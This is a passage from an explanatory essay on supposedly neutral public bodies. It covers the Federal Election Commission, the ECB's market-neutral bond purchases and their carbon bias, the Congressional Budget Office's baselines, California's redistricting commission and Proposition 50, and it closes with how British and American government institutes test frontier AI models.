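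The rule left open who would fill the seats, as well as the meaning of terms such as "political committee". It limits each party to three seats but does not guarantee the other party any. A president could nominate three members of his own party and an independent who agreed with them, giving them four votes in total. The main obstacles are the Senate and a custom of nominating Republicans and Democrats in pairs. According to *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners*, from Senator Alex Padilla's office, eight Democratic senators objected that Trump had ignored this custom and passed over their party's proposed candidate.

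Commissioners who voted against enforcement filled the first gap, and the D.C. Circuit strengthened their position. The president gained more control over the second gap in June 2026, when the Supreme Court made it easier for presidents to dismiss members of independent agencies. Weeks later, Trump used the decision to remove both Democrats from the Election Assistance Commission, a separate bipartisan body that certifies voting systems, according to NHPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026). A president who can empty seats on the FEC can stop its enforcement alone, though he still needs others to start it.

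Groups that wanted a narrower reading of the law have gained most from ties, while the missing quorum favours campaigns willing to take legal risks over cautious ones. In April 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked whether she could spend campaign funds on childcare while she voted, and the commission couldn't answer. She told CBS News that she didn't want to get in trouble, but a less cautious campaign could spend the money without an answer.

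Congress could avoid ties by giving the commission an odd number of members. The For the People Act, which the House passed in 2021, would have done this. But whoever chose the extra member might then control the close cases, which the present rule guards against. A narrower reform would let the staff investigate after a tied vote but still require four votes for any penalty. Neither party could then punish its rivals alone, and commissioners would more often know the facts before they voted. An investigation can hurt a candidate even if it finds no violation, but federal law already keeps these investigations confidential while they are under way.

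Neither reform would help a commission without a quorum. The law lets members stay on after their terms expire until a successor takes office, as Weintraub did for years. But commissioners can still resign, and the law did not stop Trump from removing Weintraub.

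## The European Central Bank and market neutrality

From 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, aimed to buy company bonds in proportion to the eligible bonds already on the market. Its officials called this market neutrality. This baseline affected every company bond the bank bought, whereas the Federal Election Commission's default matters only when its members disagree. Critics compared the purchases with the makeup of the economy instead of the bond market, and found that they favoured industries with high carbon emissions.

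### What the bank bought

By 2016 the ECB had cut its main interest rate about as far as it thought it could, and inflation was still below its target of just under 2%. In June it began buying corporate bonds, which are debts that companies sell to investors. Heavy buying pushes up the price of a company's bonds, so the company can borrow more cheaply when it next issues bonds. The ECB hoped companies would then invest more.

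To qualify, a bond had to be in euros, come from a non-bank company in the euro area, and have between six months and 30 years left to run. At least one rating agency had to rate it investment grade, meaning unlikely to default. The ECB also had to accept it as collateral for loans to banks. In *The climate impact of quantitative easing*, Matikainen, Campiglio and Zenghelis (2017) counted about 80,000 corporate bonds in euros, of which 1,156 met all the conditions.

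Suppose one sector issues 30% of eligible bonds but produces 10% of the economy's output, and the bank spends €100 billion on bonds. If it buys in proportion to the bond market, it spends €30 billion on the sector's bonds. If it buys in proportion to output, it spends €10 billion. Officials can apply either rule equally to every sector, per euro of eligible debt or per euro of output, without an opinion about any of them. But the choice of rule changes how much the bank spends on this sector's bonds by €20 billion.

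If the bank buys bonds in proportion to the market, it never has to buy more of a sector's bonds than exist. Suppose there are €500 billion of eligible bonds, and retailers produce 40% of output but issue only 5% of the bonds, or €25 billion. If the bank bought €100 billion of bonds in proportion to output, it would need €40 billion of retailers' bonds.

### Measuring the carbon bias

The central banks that made the purchases published a list of the bonds they held, but not how much they held of each. Matikainen and her co-authors therefore estimated each sector's share of the purchases from the total value of each listed bond and the sector of the company that issued it. They then compared this with the sector's share of greenhouse gas emissions and of gross value added, a measure of output. Manufacturing together with electricity and gas supply accounted for 62.1% of purchases and 58.5%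 of emissions, but only 18% of value added.

They also followed the shares of particular industries as each condition for eligibility removed some bonds:

| Bonds included | Utilities | Renewable energy companies |
|---|---|---|
| All corporate bonds in euros | 4.97% | 0.18% |
| Most financial companies removed | 14.89% | 0.55% |
| Right maturity | 14.87% | 0.54% |
| Investment grade | 20.45% | 0.26% |
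| All conditions met | 24.45% | 0.02% |
| Estimated purchases | 24.67% | 0.00% |

The last two rows are almost the same, so the ECB seems to have followed its rule closely. The skew towards utilities came from the market that the ECB chose to mirror. Leaving out banks tripled the utilities' share, and the rating and collateral conditions added about ten percentage points. Sector is a crude measure of pollution, though, because a utility that runs wind farms counts the same as one that burns coal.

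The New Economics Foundation, a think tank that wanted the ECB to abandon market neutrality, published a second check. *Decarbonising is Easy* (Dafermos, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) found that carbon-intensive sectors accounted for 62.7% of the value of the bonds on the ECB's list, against 29.1% of value added and 17.8% of employment. These sectors made up 55.8% of the eligible market, and the report attributes the increase to market neutrality. That is doubtful, because a bank that buys in proportion to the market should reproduce the market's shares. The increase may instead come from the method, which counts the full value of every bond of which the ECB held any part, €1,073 billion in all, when the bank's actual holdings were €241.6 billion.

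A third study, by Melina Papoutsi, Monika Piazzesi and Martin Schneider, had better data because it used the ECB's own records of its holdings. Isabel Schnabel, who sits on the ECB's Executive Board, presented their results in *From green neglect to green dominance?* (2021). The study's baseline was capital income, which is a sector's value added minus what it pays its workers. This baseline answers a fair objection to the earlier studies, that power stations need more capital than shops and would borrow more even in an unbiased market. Services earned over 60% of capital income but made up a smaller share of the ECB's holdings, while manufacturing, utilities, carmakers and transport made up a larger share of the holdings than of capital income. The explanation was that large companies in high-emission sectors own a lot of plant and equipment, which they can offer as security, so they are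 more likely to issue bonds.

The bias therefore appears whether the baseline is output, employment or capital income. It was also present almost from the start, rather than developing later. Manufacturing and electricity made up 62.1% of estimated purchases in 2017 and, on the think tank's figures, 58.9% in 2020. Critics showed that the market neutrality rule had been neutral only in that it treated each euro of eligible debt equally.

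It is less certain how much the purchases helped polluters. Dafermos and his co-authors cite ECB research that found borrowing costs fell significantly for eligible bonds relative to ineligible ones. The ECB's Governing Council, which decides monetary policy, noted in December 2017 that the extra interest investors demand for risk had shrunk on both kinds of bond, and took this as a sign that the purchases had a neutral effect. Both findings can be true if all companies benefited but those with eligible bonds benefited more.

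### From legal principle to operational tool

When the ECB began buying government bonds in 2015, Benoît Cœuré of the Executive Board said it would respect market neutrality. He meant that the bank would try to move prices without stopping buyers and sellers from discovering what a bond was worth. In December 2016 *The Guardian* reported that the ECB was buying the bonds of fossil fuel companies. Members of the European Parliament asked why, and bank officials replied that the purchases had to be neutral. By 2018 Mario Draghi, then the bank's president, was using "market neutrality" to mean a portfolio that mirrored the eligible bonds.

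Some officials treated market neutrality as a legal duty. Jens Weidmann, the president of Germany's central bank, argued in 2019 that favouring green bonds would violate a principle based on Article 127 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article requires the ECB to respect "an open market economy with free competition, favouring an efficient allocation of resources", but does not mention market neutrality. Within weeks Christine Lagarde, Draghi's successor, told Parliament that neutrality was not in the treaty and was only a way of putting the open-market principle into practice.

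Solana and Goldoni, in *The legal nature of market neutrality in the euro area's monetary policy*, searched ECB documents from 1999 to 2023 and found "market neutrality" or a close variant 216 times. It meant mirroring a market in 83 cases, avoiding distortion in 58, and a hedge fund strategy in 31. In the other 44, the meaning was unclear to them. Earlier legal scholars had mostly called neutrality a policy the bank imposed on itself. Solana and Goldoni think the duty to avoid distortion is part of the treaty principle, while mirroring a market rests on a decision of the Governing Council. If they are right, the council could change what it mirrors without a new treaty, but it could not ignore the effect on markets.

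Schnabel proposed such a change in a June 2021 speech, *From market neutrality to market efficiency* (Schnabel, 2021). She argued that because companies do not pay the full cost of their emissions, bond prices understate the damage, and a central bank that copies the market repeats the error. Since the treaty favours an efficient allocation of resources, she said, the ECB should replace market neutrality with "market efficiency". She added that the ECB already departed from neutrality by setting eligibility conditions, and by dividing its government bond purchases according to each country's share in the ECB's capital instead of the size of its debt.

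Weidmann and Schnabel relied on the same sentence of the treaty, but he stressed the open market and she stressed efficiency. The wording had not changed, but officials had begun to use it for a new purpose, which Mahoney and Thelen call conversion.

In July 2022 the ECB (2022) decided to take climate change into account in its corporate bond purchases. It gave each issuer a climate score based on past emissions, targets for reducing them and the quality of its disclosures, according to Linklaters' *ECB provides further details on decarbonising corporate bond holdings* (2022). The ECB then tilted every corporate purchase settled from 1 October towards issuers with better scores. By then it held more than €385 billion in corporate bonds, as ESG Today's *ECB Introduces Climate Scores to Decarbonize €387 Billion Corporate Bond Portfolio* (2022) reported.

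Suppose two utilities have issued equal amounts of eligible bonds and the bank plans to buy €30 billion of them. If it mirrors the market, it buys €15 billion of each company's bonds. With a tilt, it might buy €20 billion from the company with the better score and €10 billion from the other. But if the scores compare companies only with others in their sector, the bank still buys €30 billion of utilities' bonds, and the carbon bias between sectors stays the same.

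The ECB added the tilt to the old rule, a kind of change known as layering. In November 2022 Lagarde wrote that the limits on purchases still depended mainly on how much debt each issuer had in the market. She now called market neutrality "an operational tool, not a legal requirement".

### After the purchases ended

The tilt had little time to work. The ECB had stopped expanding its main bond programme in July 2022, so it could tilt only the money it reinvested as old bonds matured. It ended those reinvestments in July 2023 and stopped reinvesting under a separate pandemic programme at the end of 2024, which left no purchases to tilt.

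The bank has since moved its climate policy to its collateral rules. When a commercial bank pledges an asset, the ECB lends less than the asset is worth, in case it has to sell it at a loss. Since 15 June 2026 it has made a further reduction for company bonds, called a climate factor. Two of its staff, Broeders and Gybas (2026), in *Climate factors*, explain that it starts from a score with three parts multiplied together:

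- how much a sudden climate-related shock, such as a change in policy or technology, would hurt the company's sector;
- how exposed the company is, judging by its emissions, targets and disclosures;
- the square root of the time left until the bond matures.

A bond with eight years to run thus scores twice as high as an otherwise identical bond with two. The ECB converts the scores into factors within a narrow range. In the authors' example, a €100 bond with an ordinary reduction of 10% previously supported a loan of €90. With a climate factor of 0.978, it supports a loan of €88.

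The immediate effect is small, because these bonds make up less than 2% of the collateral that banks pledge, according to Green Central Banking's *ECB expands its climate factor to shield the EU from climate-related shocks* (2026). In July the ECB (2026) decided to extend the measure to some company loans, no earlier than the end of 2027, and capped the extra reduction at 5%.

The justification has changed too. In 2022 the bank gave two aims, to reduce its own financial risk and to support the green transition. Broeders and Gybas justify the climate factor as protection against losses. A lender can protect itself against losses without taking a position on climate policy, so this reason comes closer to procedural neutrality. Estimating those losses still requires judgement, because there is little history of climate shocks and ECB staff have to work from scenarios. Utilities, materials and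 transport tend to face the largest reductions, so the policy's effects are not neutral between sectors.

### Who should choose between industries

Someone could accept all the figures on carbon bias and still defend the old baseline. Yves Mersch, then on the Executive Board, argued in 2018 that the purchases were meant to stabilise the whole economy, and that elected governments should decide which industries to close and when. On this view, favouring green bonds would amount to industrial policy and might expose the bank to lawsuits, while governments that want lower carbon emissions can tax them. Polluting companies would then find it harder to borrow, and a central bank that mirrored the market would buy fewer of their bonds without having to judge any company.

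This is a good reason for caution, but the bank still made choices when it mirrored the market. It decided to buy bonds, which large industrial companies issue more readily than others, and it accepted rating agencies' opinions about which ones were safe. The treaty also requires the bank to support the EU's general economic policies where this does not endanger price stability and, like every EU institution, to take environmental protection into account. Schnabel inferred that if two measures would serve price stability equally well, the ECB had to choose the one more in line with EU policies.

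Critics of the new approach object that unelected officials now decide which companies can borrow more cheaply. Lagarde replied to Parliament in July 2022 that the ECB acts "in conjunction with the policies decided by other policymakers". Schnabel likewise said that the bank had no power to make climate policy on its own but could take guidance from the high priority elected leaders had given the climate. She preferred tilting to a ban on polluters' bonds because a company that can never qualify gains nothing by cutting its emissions. The bank also said that the total amount it bought would depend only on monetary policy, as Gulf Times' *ECB to adjust corporate bond holdings* reported.

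These replies show that elected leaders chose the goal, but officials still chose how to pursue it. No treaty article specifies how much a company's emissions should count compared with its promises to reduce them. The EU has many other economic policies, and officials also decided that this one should affect bond purchases.

Market efficiency requires an even harder judgement about how much damage emissions do. Suppose a company makes a profit of €100 million and emits a million tonnes of carbon dioxide. It leaves society €50 million better off if each tonne does €50 of damage, but €50 million worse off if each tonne does €150. The estimate of damage per tonne depends partly on how much weight people give to future generations, which is a substantive value judgement. The ECB has a stronger case when it argues from its own financial risk, since any lender has to estimate that.

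### The five questions

Market neutrality applied only to companies with eligible bonds, which the European Central Bank supported in proportion to their debt. Companies that borrowed from banks, sold shares or had weaker credit ratings received no direct support. Most of the renewable energy companies in the 2017 study were in this group.

The treaty did not define an efficient allocation, and the principle of neutrality did not specify which market to mirror. ECB officials settled both questions, first by choosing the existing bond market and later by deciding not to rely on it alone. Rating agencies, which had no public mandate, also helped define the market.

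Large industrial companies and utilities gained from the first baseline. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence of lobbying before calling this capture, and the structure of the bond market explains the pattern without any lobbying. Companies with better climate scores gained from the tilt, but only briefly.

Parliament could question the ECB's president but not give her orders, because the treaty protects the bank's independence, and changing the treaty would take the agreement of every member state. The Governing Council made the correction itself, after outsiders had used the published list of bonds to compare its purchases with the rest of the economy. The ECB could make such checks easier by publishing how much it holds from each issuer and comparing the totals with several baselines. The new rules for loans make checks harder, because the ECB will not disclose the climate factors of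 individual loans. Borrowers may have good reasons to want their loans kept private, but the bank could still publish the average climate factor for each sector.

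## A budget office and a redistricting commission built to be nonpartisan

The broadcasting regulator, the election commission and the central bank all drew attention because people accused them of favouring someone. Cases chosen that way cannot show how often neutral bodies fail. Suppose a country has 100 such bodies and 20 of them come to favour one side. A researcher who studies four of the 20 will find failure every time, although the true rate is one in five. She will also struggle to find the cause. If politicians appointed the members of all four, she might blame the appointments, but politicians may also have appointed the members of the 80 bodies that stayed neutral. The political scientist Barbara Geddes made this a standard warning in her field in 1990.

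Two American bodies with good reputations provide some of the missing comparison. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what laws will cost, and the California Citizens Redistricting Commission draws the state's electoral districts. We can't calculate a failure rate from two hand-picked successes either, but they can show whether a neutral body is bound to fail. In 2025 politicians bypassed both without replacing anyone who worked there.

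### Who runs the budget office

Congress created the CBO in 1974 so that lawmakers would not have to rely on the president's figures. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate jointly appoint the director, after hearing from each chamber's budget committee. The statute, as published by govinfo, requires them to choose "without regard to political affiliation and solely on the basis of his fitness". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office*, the two committees informally take turns recommending a candidate. The director serves for four years and can be reappointed.

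None of this gives the minority party a vote. When one party controls both chambers, it can pick the director alone, and a court is unlikely to second-guess its view of a candidate's fitness. In 2015 Republicans, who had just won both chambers, decided not to reappoint Douglas Elmendorf, despite what The Conversation called his widespread reputation for fairness. They chose Keith Hall, an economist who had worked in George W. Bush's White House. Two years later Hall's office estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people without insurance. PBS notes that the present director, Phillip Swagel, also worked for Bush, and his estimates have annoyed Republicans at least as much. Two directors are a small sample, but both published figures that hurt the party they had worked for.

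Philip Joyce, who studies public budgeting at the University of Maryland, credits the staff for the CBO's nonpartisanship. In a 2025 article on the economics blog Econbrowser, he points to the legal duty to hire them without regard to party and to the culture that the first director, Alice Rivlin, established. New directors also keep their predecessors' staff, which the CBO calls a firm tradition. A director who wanted a slanted estimate would therefore need help from analysts hired by earlier directors.

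Swagel's term as CBO director ends in January 2027, as Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. In November, *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, listed the CBO appointment among the matters complicating the outgoing Congress's last weeks.

### How far off its forecasts are

The CBO publishes descriptions of how it prepares its budget projections and economic forecasts. Its director explained in testimony, for example, that when an agency proposes a regulation, the office counts only part of the effect, often 50%, because the regulation may never come into force (CBO, 2024). Every year the office compares its projections with what happened and posts the data online.

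The comparison measures both the size and the direction of the office's errors. If the office overestimates the deficit by 2% of GDP one year and underestimates it by 2% the next, its average error is 2% of GDP when direction is ignored and zero when direction is counted. Large errors may only mean that budgets are hard to predict, but errors that are mostly in the same direction could be a sign of bias.

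According to the CBO (2026), its deficit projections for the coming fiscal year have missed by an average of 1.1% of GDP since 1985. They were too high about two-thirds of the time, though by only 0.2% of GDP on average. Revenue projections missed by 6% and were too high about as often as too low. Spending projections missed by 3%. Slightly overestimating deficits doesn't obviously help either party, since both want to spend money or cut taxes when in power.

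The error in a single year can be much larger. In May 2022 the CBO underestimated the 2023 deficit by 3.9% of GDP. In January 2025 it projected $76 billion from customs duties that year, but the government collected $195 billion. Almost all of the difference came from President Trump's tariff increases, and the office does not try to predict such decisions.

An opinion piece in RealClearMarkets (2026) used the 6% figure to argue that the CBO repeatedly underestimates revenue and so discourages tax cuts. But that figure measures only the size of the errors, not their direction. An earlier review, listed in CBO's *Accuracy of Projections*, found that the office had overestimated revenue by an average of 1.2% for the coming year and 5.6% for the sixth year. If anything, overestimates make tax cuts look more affordable.

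These reviews test projections of the whole budget, but most political fights are about single bills. An office could forecast total revenue well and still favor one party's bills in its estimates. Checking a bill's estimate afterwards is hard because the economy and other laws change at the same time. The record therefore makes crude bias unlikely but doesn't rule out subtle bias.

### Complaints from both parties

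Democrats were furious in 1994 when the CBO found that President Clinton's health plan would raise deficits, E&E News reported. They later disputed its estimates for the Affordable Care Act and President Biden's Build Back Better plan, WFDD reported. The office had also criticised the Carter administration's claims about energy policy and the Reagan administration's promise to balance the budget, according to EconoFact.

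In 2025 the criticism came from Republicans. Trump called the office "very hostile", and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, called it "a referee that tries to sack our quarterback". Both remarks come from a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Econbrowser's *First thing we do, let's kill all the beancounters*. The White House press secretary said no CBO employee had given money to a Republican since 2000, according to NOTUS's *Leavitt Dismisses CBO as a 'Partisan' Institution That Can't Be Trusted*. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that a conservative think tank matched 84% of the staff to voter records and found that 78.9% of the matched staff were registered Democrats and 12.5% were registered Republicans.

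Committed partisans tend to see even fair treatment as hostile, so complaints from both sides don't prove that the office is neutral. The staff's party registration is a reasonable cause for suspicion, but it can't show that an estimate was wrong. The think tank also claimed that the office's scoring errors had benefited Democratic proposals. A pattern of errors favoring one party is the right kind of evidence to look for, though whether one appears depends heavily on which bills are counted.

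### The 2025 change of baseline

Many of the tax cuts that Republicans passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025. The CBO normally measures a bill against current law, including any changes already scheduled. For example, current law caps the deduction for state and local taxes at $40,000 in 2025 and at $10,000 after 2029, and the CBO's forecast includes that drop (CBO, 2025). Making the 2017 cuts permanent costs trillions of dollars on this baseline, but nothing on a "current policy" baseline, which assumes that today's tax rates will continue even if they are scheduled to expire.

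Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill through the Senate with a simple majority. A senator can object if part of such a bill would raise deficits beyond the years it covers, usually ten, and overcoming a valid objection takes 60 votes. Lindsey Graham, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, therefore had the tax cuts measured against current policy. The CBO prepared estimates on both baselines and set out the results in a letter to the committee's senior Democrat, CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025):

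| Baseline | Effect of the tax section on deficits, 2025–2034 | Effect after 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | Increase of nearly $3.5 trillion | Increase |
| Graham's baseline | Decrease of $0.3 trillion | No increase |

The presiding officer ruled that the Senate had to rely on the committee's figures. When Democrats questioned him, he confirmed that the Senate had only ever used the current-law baseline to enforce its reconciliation rules. He also confirmed that the tax section combined current policy for taxes with current law for health programmes, according to the Congressional Record (2025). Republicans upheld his ruling.

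Graham replied that earlier chairmen had also changed baselines, as Kent Conrad did for a farm bill in 2008 and Bernie Sanders did for the Head Start preschool programme in 2022. Sheldon Whitehouse, another former chairman, said he had used the same power only to settle a technical point, with a Republican's agreement. A better argument for Graham's side is that, by law, the CBO's baseline assumes many large spending programmes will continue after their authority lapses but most temporary tax cuts will end on schedule. Renewing a food programme can therefore look free while renewing a tax cut looks expensive, so the old baseline was not quite neutral either.

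But Republicans had relied on that yardstick in 2017, when they kept the official cost of the cuts down by giving them an expiry date. If a majority passes a $100 billion tax cut for one year and then makes it permanent, with the extension measured against current policy, the recorded cost is $100 billion for the first step and zero for the second, although the government loses $1 trillion over ten years. Congress could avoid this by treating the cut as permanent both times or as temporary both times.

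The CBO kept publishing unwelcome figures. Newsmax's *CBO Forecasts Higher Deficits Under Trump* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the office projected the new law would add $4.7 trillion to deficits over ten years. The office also forecast 2.2% growth for the year, while administration officials were talking of 3–4%.

### Choosing California's mapmakers

California's legislators used to draw their own districts. Voters gave the job to a citizens' commission in 2008 and added the congressional districts in 2010. Choosing its 14 members takes five steps:

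1. Voters apply. The rules exclude recent candidates, lobbyists, party officials and large donors, along with their close relatives.
2. Three state auditors, one from each major party and one from neither, pick 60 finalists: 20 Democrats, 20 Republicans and 20 others.
3. Four legislative leaders, two from each party, may each strike two names from each group.
4. The State Auditor draws eight members by lot from the names that remain.
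5. Those eight choose six more, which brings the total to five Democrats, five Republicans and four others.

A map needs nine votes, including at least three from each group. The commissioners must give districts equal populations, obey federal voting rights law and try to keep cities and communities together. They may not favour a party or consider where incumbents live. If they cannot agree, the state supreme court appoints experts to draw the map, so neither party can count on getting its way by blocking agreement, whereas commissioners who oppose enforcement at the Federal Election Commission can. The commission approved its first congressional map by 12 votes to 2 in 2011, and all its maps unanimously in 2021.

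### How balanced the maps were

In *Redistricting California* (2012), Vladimir Kogan and Eric McGhee compared the commission's first maps with the legislature's previous ones. They found the new districts were more compact, kept more communities together and gave minorities more opportunities to elect representatives. Elections also became more competitive. Under the old map, only one of California's 53 congressional seats changed party in the five general elections from 2002 to 2010, although 2006 and 2010 brought large national swings. Under the commission's first map, seven changed party in 2018 alone.

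Competitive maps can still favour one party. In 2024 Republicans won about 40% of California's votes for the House of Representatives but only nine of its 52 seats. A proportional share would have been about 20, but proportionality is a poor baseline for single-member districts, because a party with 40% of the vote spread evenly across the state would win no seats. A
better comparison is the map a Democratic consultant drew in 2025 to unseat five of the nine Republicans. The commission had evidently left Republicans several seats that a partisan mapmaker would have targeted, so its map was not an all-out Democratic gerrymander, though it could still have leaned slightly towards Democrats.

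The commission's openness may have been a weakness. In 2011 ProPublica reported that Democratic members of Congress had used groups posing as local residents to ask for district lines that suited them. Democrats dismissed the story. If the story was accurate, the commissioners would have had trouble noticing the tactic because they had chosen not to use party data.

### Proposition 50

In 2025 Texas Republicans redrew their congressional districts at Trump's urging, hoping to gain at least five seats. *Democrats' blue wave beat Texas' GOP gerrymanders* (Miller and Lathan, 2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote to his Texan counterpart and offered to hold off on redistricting if Texas did too. Texas went ahead. That November about 64% of California's voters approved Proposition 50, which replaced the commission's congressional map with one designed to help Democrats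 in 2026, 2028 and 2030. The commission's maps for the state legislature stayed in force.

KQED's *California Democrats Rally to 'Deliver' on Proposition 50. Was It Really Needed?* (2026) reported that supporters spoke of "emergency maps". Their argument was serious because the commission was neutral between the parties within California, but control of the House is decided nationally. If one state redraws its map to gain five seats for Republicans and another keeps a fair map, the House shifts five seats toward Republicans. Opponents replied that retaliation would destroy the restraint it was meant to defend. Mike Madrid, a Republican critic of Trump, called it a "very, very dangerous" precedent. Retaliation also does nothing for the Texans whom the first gerrymander hurt, and it harms some Californians in the same way.

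Democrats won all five targeted seats in November 2026, each by about 14 points or more, according to projections relayed in UA.News' *Democrats projected to win five redistricted California districts* (2026). In Texas, Republicans won only one of the seats they had redrawn the map to gain, and Democrats came out one seat ahead in the state.

It is unclear how much the new California map mattered. Nationally, Democrats improved on their 2024 margin by 15 points and flipped more than two dozen House seats, according to CBS News' *All the House districts that flipped in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). The Republican consultant Rob Stutzman told the Los Angeles Times that Democrats would have won regardless (*California Democrats crush GOP opponents in first test of new district maps*, 2026). Paul Mitchell, who drew the map, disputed that they would have taken all five seats without it.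 Researchers could estimate the map's effect by adding up the 2026 votes within the old boundaries, although different candidates would have run there. Voters in 2025 could not have known how large the swing would be.

### Bypassing a neutral body

A body loses its neutrality when its own decisions begin to favour one side. Politicians bypass a body when they leave it as it is and get the result they want another way, such as by overriding its decision, changing what it measures or taking away part of its work. An observer can tell the two apart by checking whether the body's own work has changed. The CBO still produced its usual current-law estimate in 2025, and California's commissioners did not change any district lines.

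Most of the usual safeguards, such as balanced membership, conflict-of-interest rules and appeals, address only bias in a body's decisions, so they would not have stopped Graham or Newsom from bypassing one. A body that resists political pressure may even give politicians more reason to bypass it, and an AI auditor would face the same risk if a government could ignore its findings. Safeguards against bypassing have to bind people outside the body. For instance, the Senate could require 60 votes to change the baseline for a bill, but that would also make an unfair baseline harder to correct.

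Bypassing a nonpartisan body can be legitimate. California's voters had the power to set the commission's map aside, and they did so after an open campaign and with an end date. The new map still fails the test of swapping the parties' names, because its purpose was to help one party. Graham also acted in public and had a plausible reading of the statute, but few voters could have followed an argument about section 312 of the Budget Act.

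### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The best-supported safeguard is to stop legislators from drawing the maps. Jamie Carson, Michael Crespin and Ryan Williamson (2014) studied House elections from 1972 to 2012 and found that contests were closer where courts or commissions had drawn the districts than where legislatures had.

The evidence about who should sit on a commission is weaker. In 2021 Virginia's commission, half of them legislators, deadlocked along party lines and produced no maps, so the state's supreme court took over. New York's commission, mostly chosen by legislative leaders, sent the legislature two rival plans. California's commission, which had no legislators and four members from neither party, agreed on its maps unanimously. Three states are too few to settle the question, and the parties may have had less to fight over in California because Democrats dominate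 the state. California also adopted the lottery, the strikes and the three-group vote together, so it is impossible to tell from its experience which of them helped.

Publishing the CBO's errors has clearly helped outsiders check the office. The RealClearMarkets critic drew on its self-reviews, and those reviews also show where he went wrong. It is an assumption that publishing errors also prevents bias. The value of keeping staff from one director to the next is also assumed, since Joyce's account covers the history of one office and doesn't compare it with others.

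The instruction to ignore party when appointing a director has even less evidence behind it, because nobody outside Congress enforces it. Even a detailed appointment procedure helps only if politicians follow it. In 2026 Trump nominated one of his budget officials to lead the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, without the usual lengthy review by a statutory commission, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*.

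### The five questions

The CBO is meant to be neutral between the parties in Congress. The law lets its economists choose their forecasting methods and lets the budget committees decide which estimates count when the Senate enforces its rules. Graham used the committees' discretion, which helped supporters of the tax bill. The CBO can correct its own forecasts, but it can't correct how senators use them without action by Congress. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, warned Republicans during the debate that the move "cuts both ways". Democrats will control the Senate from January 2027 and could use the new precedent for their own bills.

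California's commission was neutral between parties, and between incumbents and challengers, but only inside California. Its rules left commissioners to decide which communities belonged together, which they did after hearing from residents and organised groups. The rules could not settle what should happen if other states gerrymandered, and voters decided that by passing Proposition 50. The commission's maps had helped challengers, and the maps that replaced them gave Democrats at least some security.

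The replacement map expires after the 2030 election unless voters extend it, and the commission is due to draw new districts after that year's census. The commission will face the same pressure if other states are still gerrymandering. Congress could remove much of that pressure by requiring every state to use an independent commission for House districts, as the For the People Act would have done.

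## Government AI testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Written law protects the Congressional Budget Office and California's redistricting commission, so politicians had to work around them. The British and American institutes that test frontier AI models have much less protection. Both governments announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and neither institute had a statute of its own. Britain has since renamed its institute once, and the United States has renamed its own twice. In 2026 American officials dropped a new director within days, reportedly told the staff to stop publishing reports, and asked companies to keep new models from the British testers.

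### What the institutes do

An AI company gives an institute access to a model, often before release. It may supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what someone who bypassed the safeguards could do. If the model completed 60 of 100 hacking tasks with the safeguards off and five with them on, the testers would report that it has considerable hacking ability and that its safeguards block most of it. The company decides whether to fix anything, and it can release the model regardless of what the testers find.

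Companies take part voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

The British government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, stated that the institute's mission was to minimise surprise to the country and humanity from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to test advanced models, do basic research and share information. Its tests were to cover weapons and cyber-attacks, loss of control over AI systems, and effects on society, including biased outputs. The paper also stated that the institute was not a regulator.

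The US Commerce Department put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Under its founding announcement, the institute was to help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to study emerging risks.

### Britain drops bias from the list

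In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle said the new focus would protect citizens from people who wanted to use AI against the country's institutions and way of life. He also presented the change as part of a plan for economic growth.

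Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but that is hard to reconcile with its founding paper, which listed biased outputs among the things to test. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected to the omission of bias. But the government's testers have still studied more than weapons and crime. For example, they have since published research on how well chatbots change people's political opinions.

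Any list of risks ranks some harms above others. Testing for help with biological weapons but not for discrimination gives a rare disaster priority over a smaller harm that may happen every day. A minister could defend this by pointing out that equality and data protection regulators already deal with discrimination, while hardly anyone else in government can test a model for weapons knowledge. People who have lost a job or been refused a loan because of a biased system may still think the government chose wrongly.

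On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The ministers who oversee the institute therefore have a conflict of interest, because they have some reason to avoid embarrassing a company whose help they want. This doesn't show that the institute's testers were lenient with any company.

### Three names in Washington

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An earlier draft kept the word "Safety" and much the same duties, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*.

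The U.S. Department of Commerce made the centre industry's main point of contact in government and told it to keep testing models under voluntary agreements. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists two further duties: to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to help ensure US dominance of international AI standards. These duties can conflict with testing, because if the centre finds a serious flaw in an American model, it becomes harder for the centre to persuade foreign governments that American models need little regulation.

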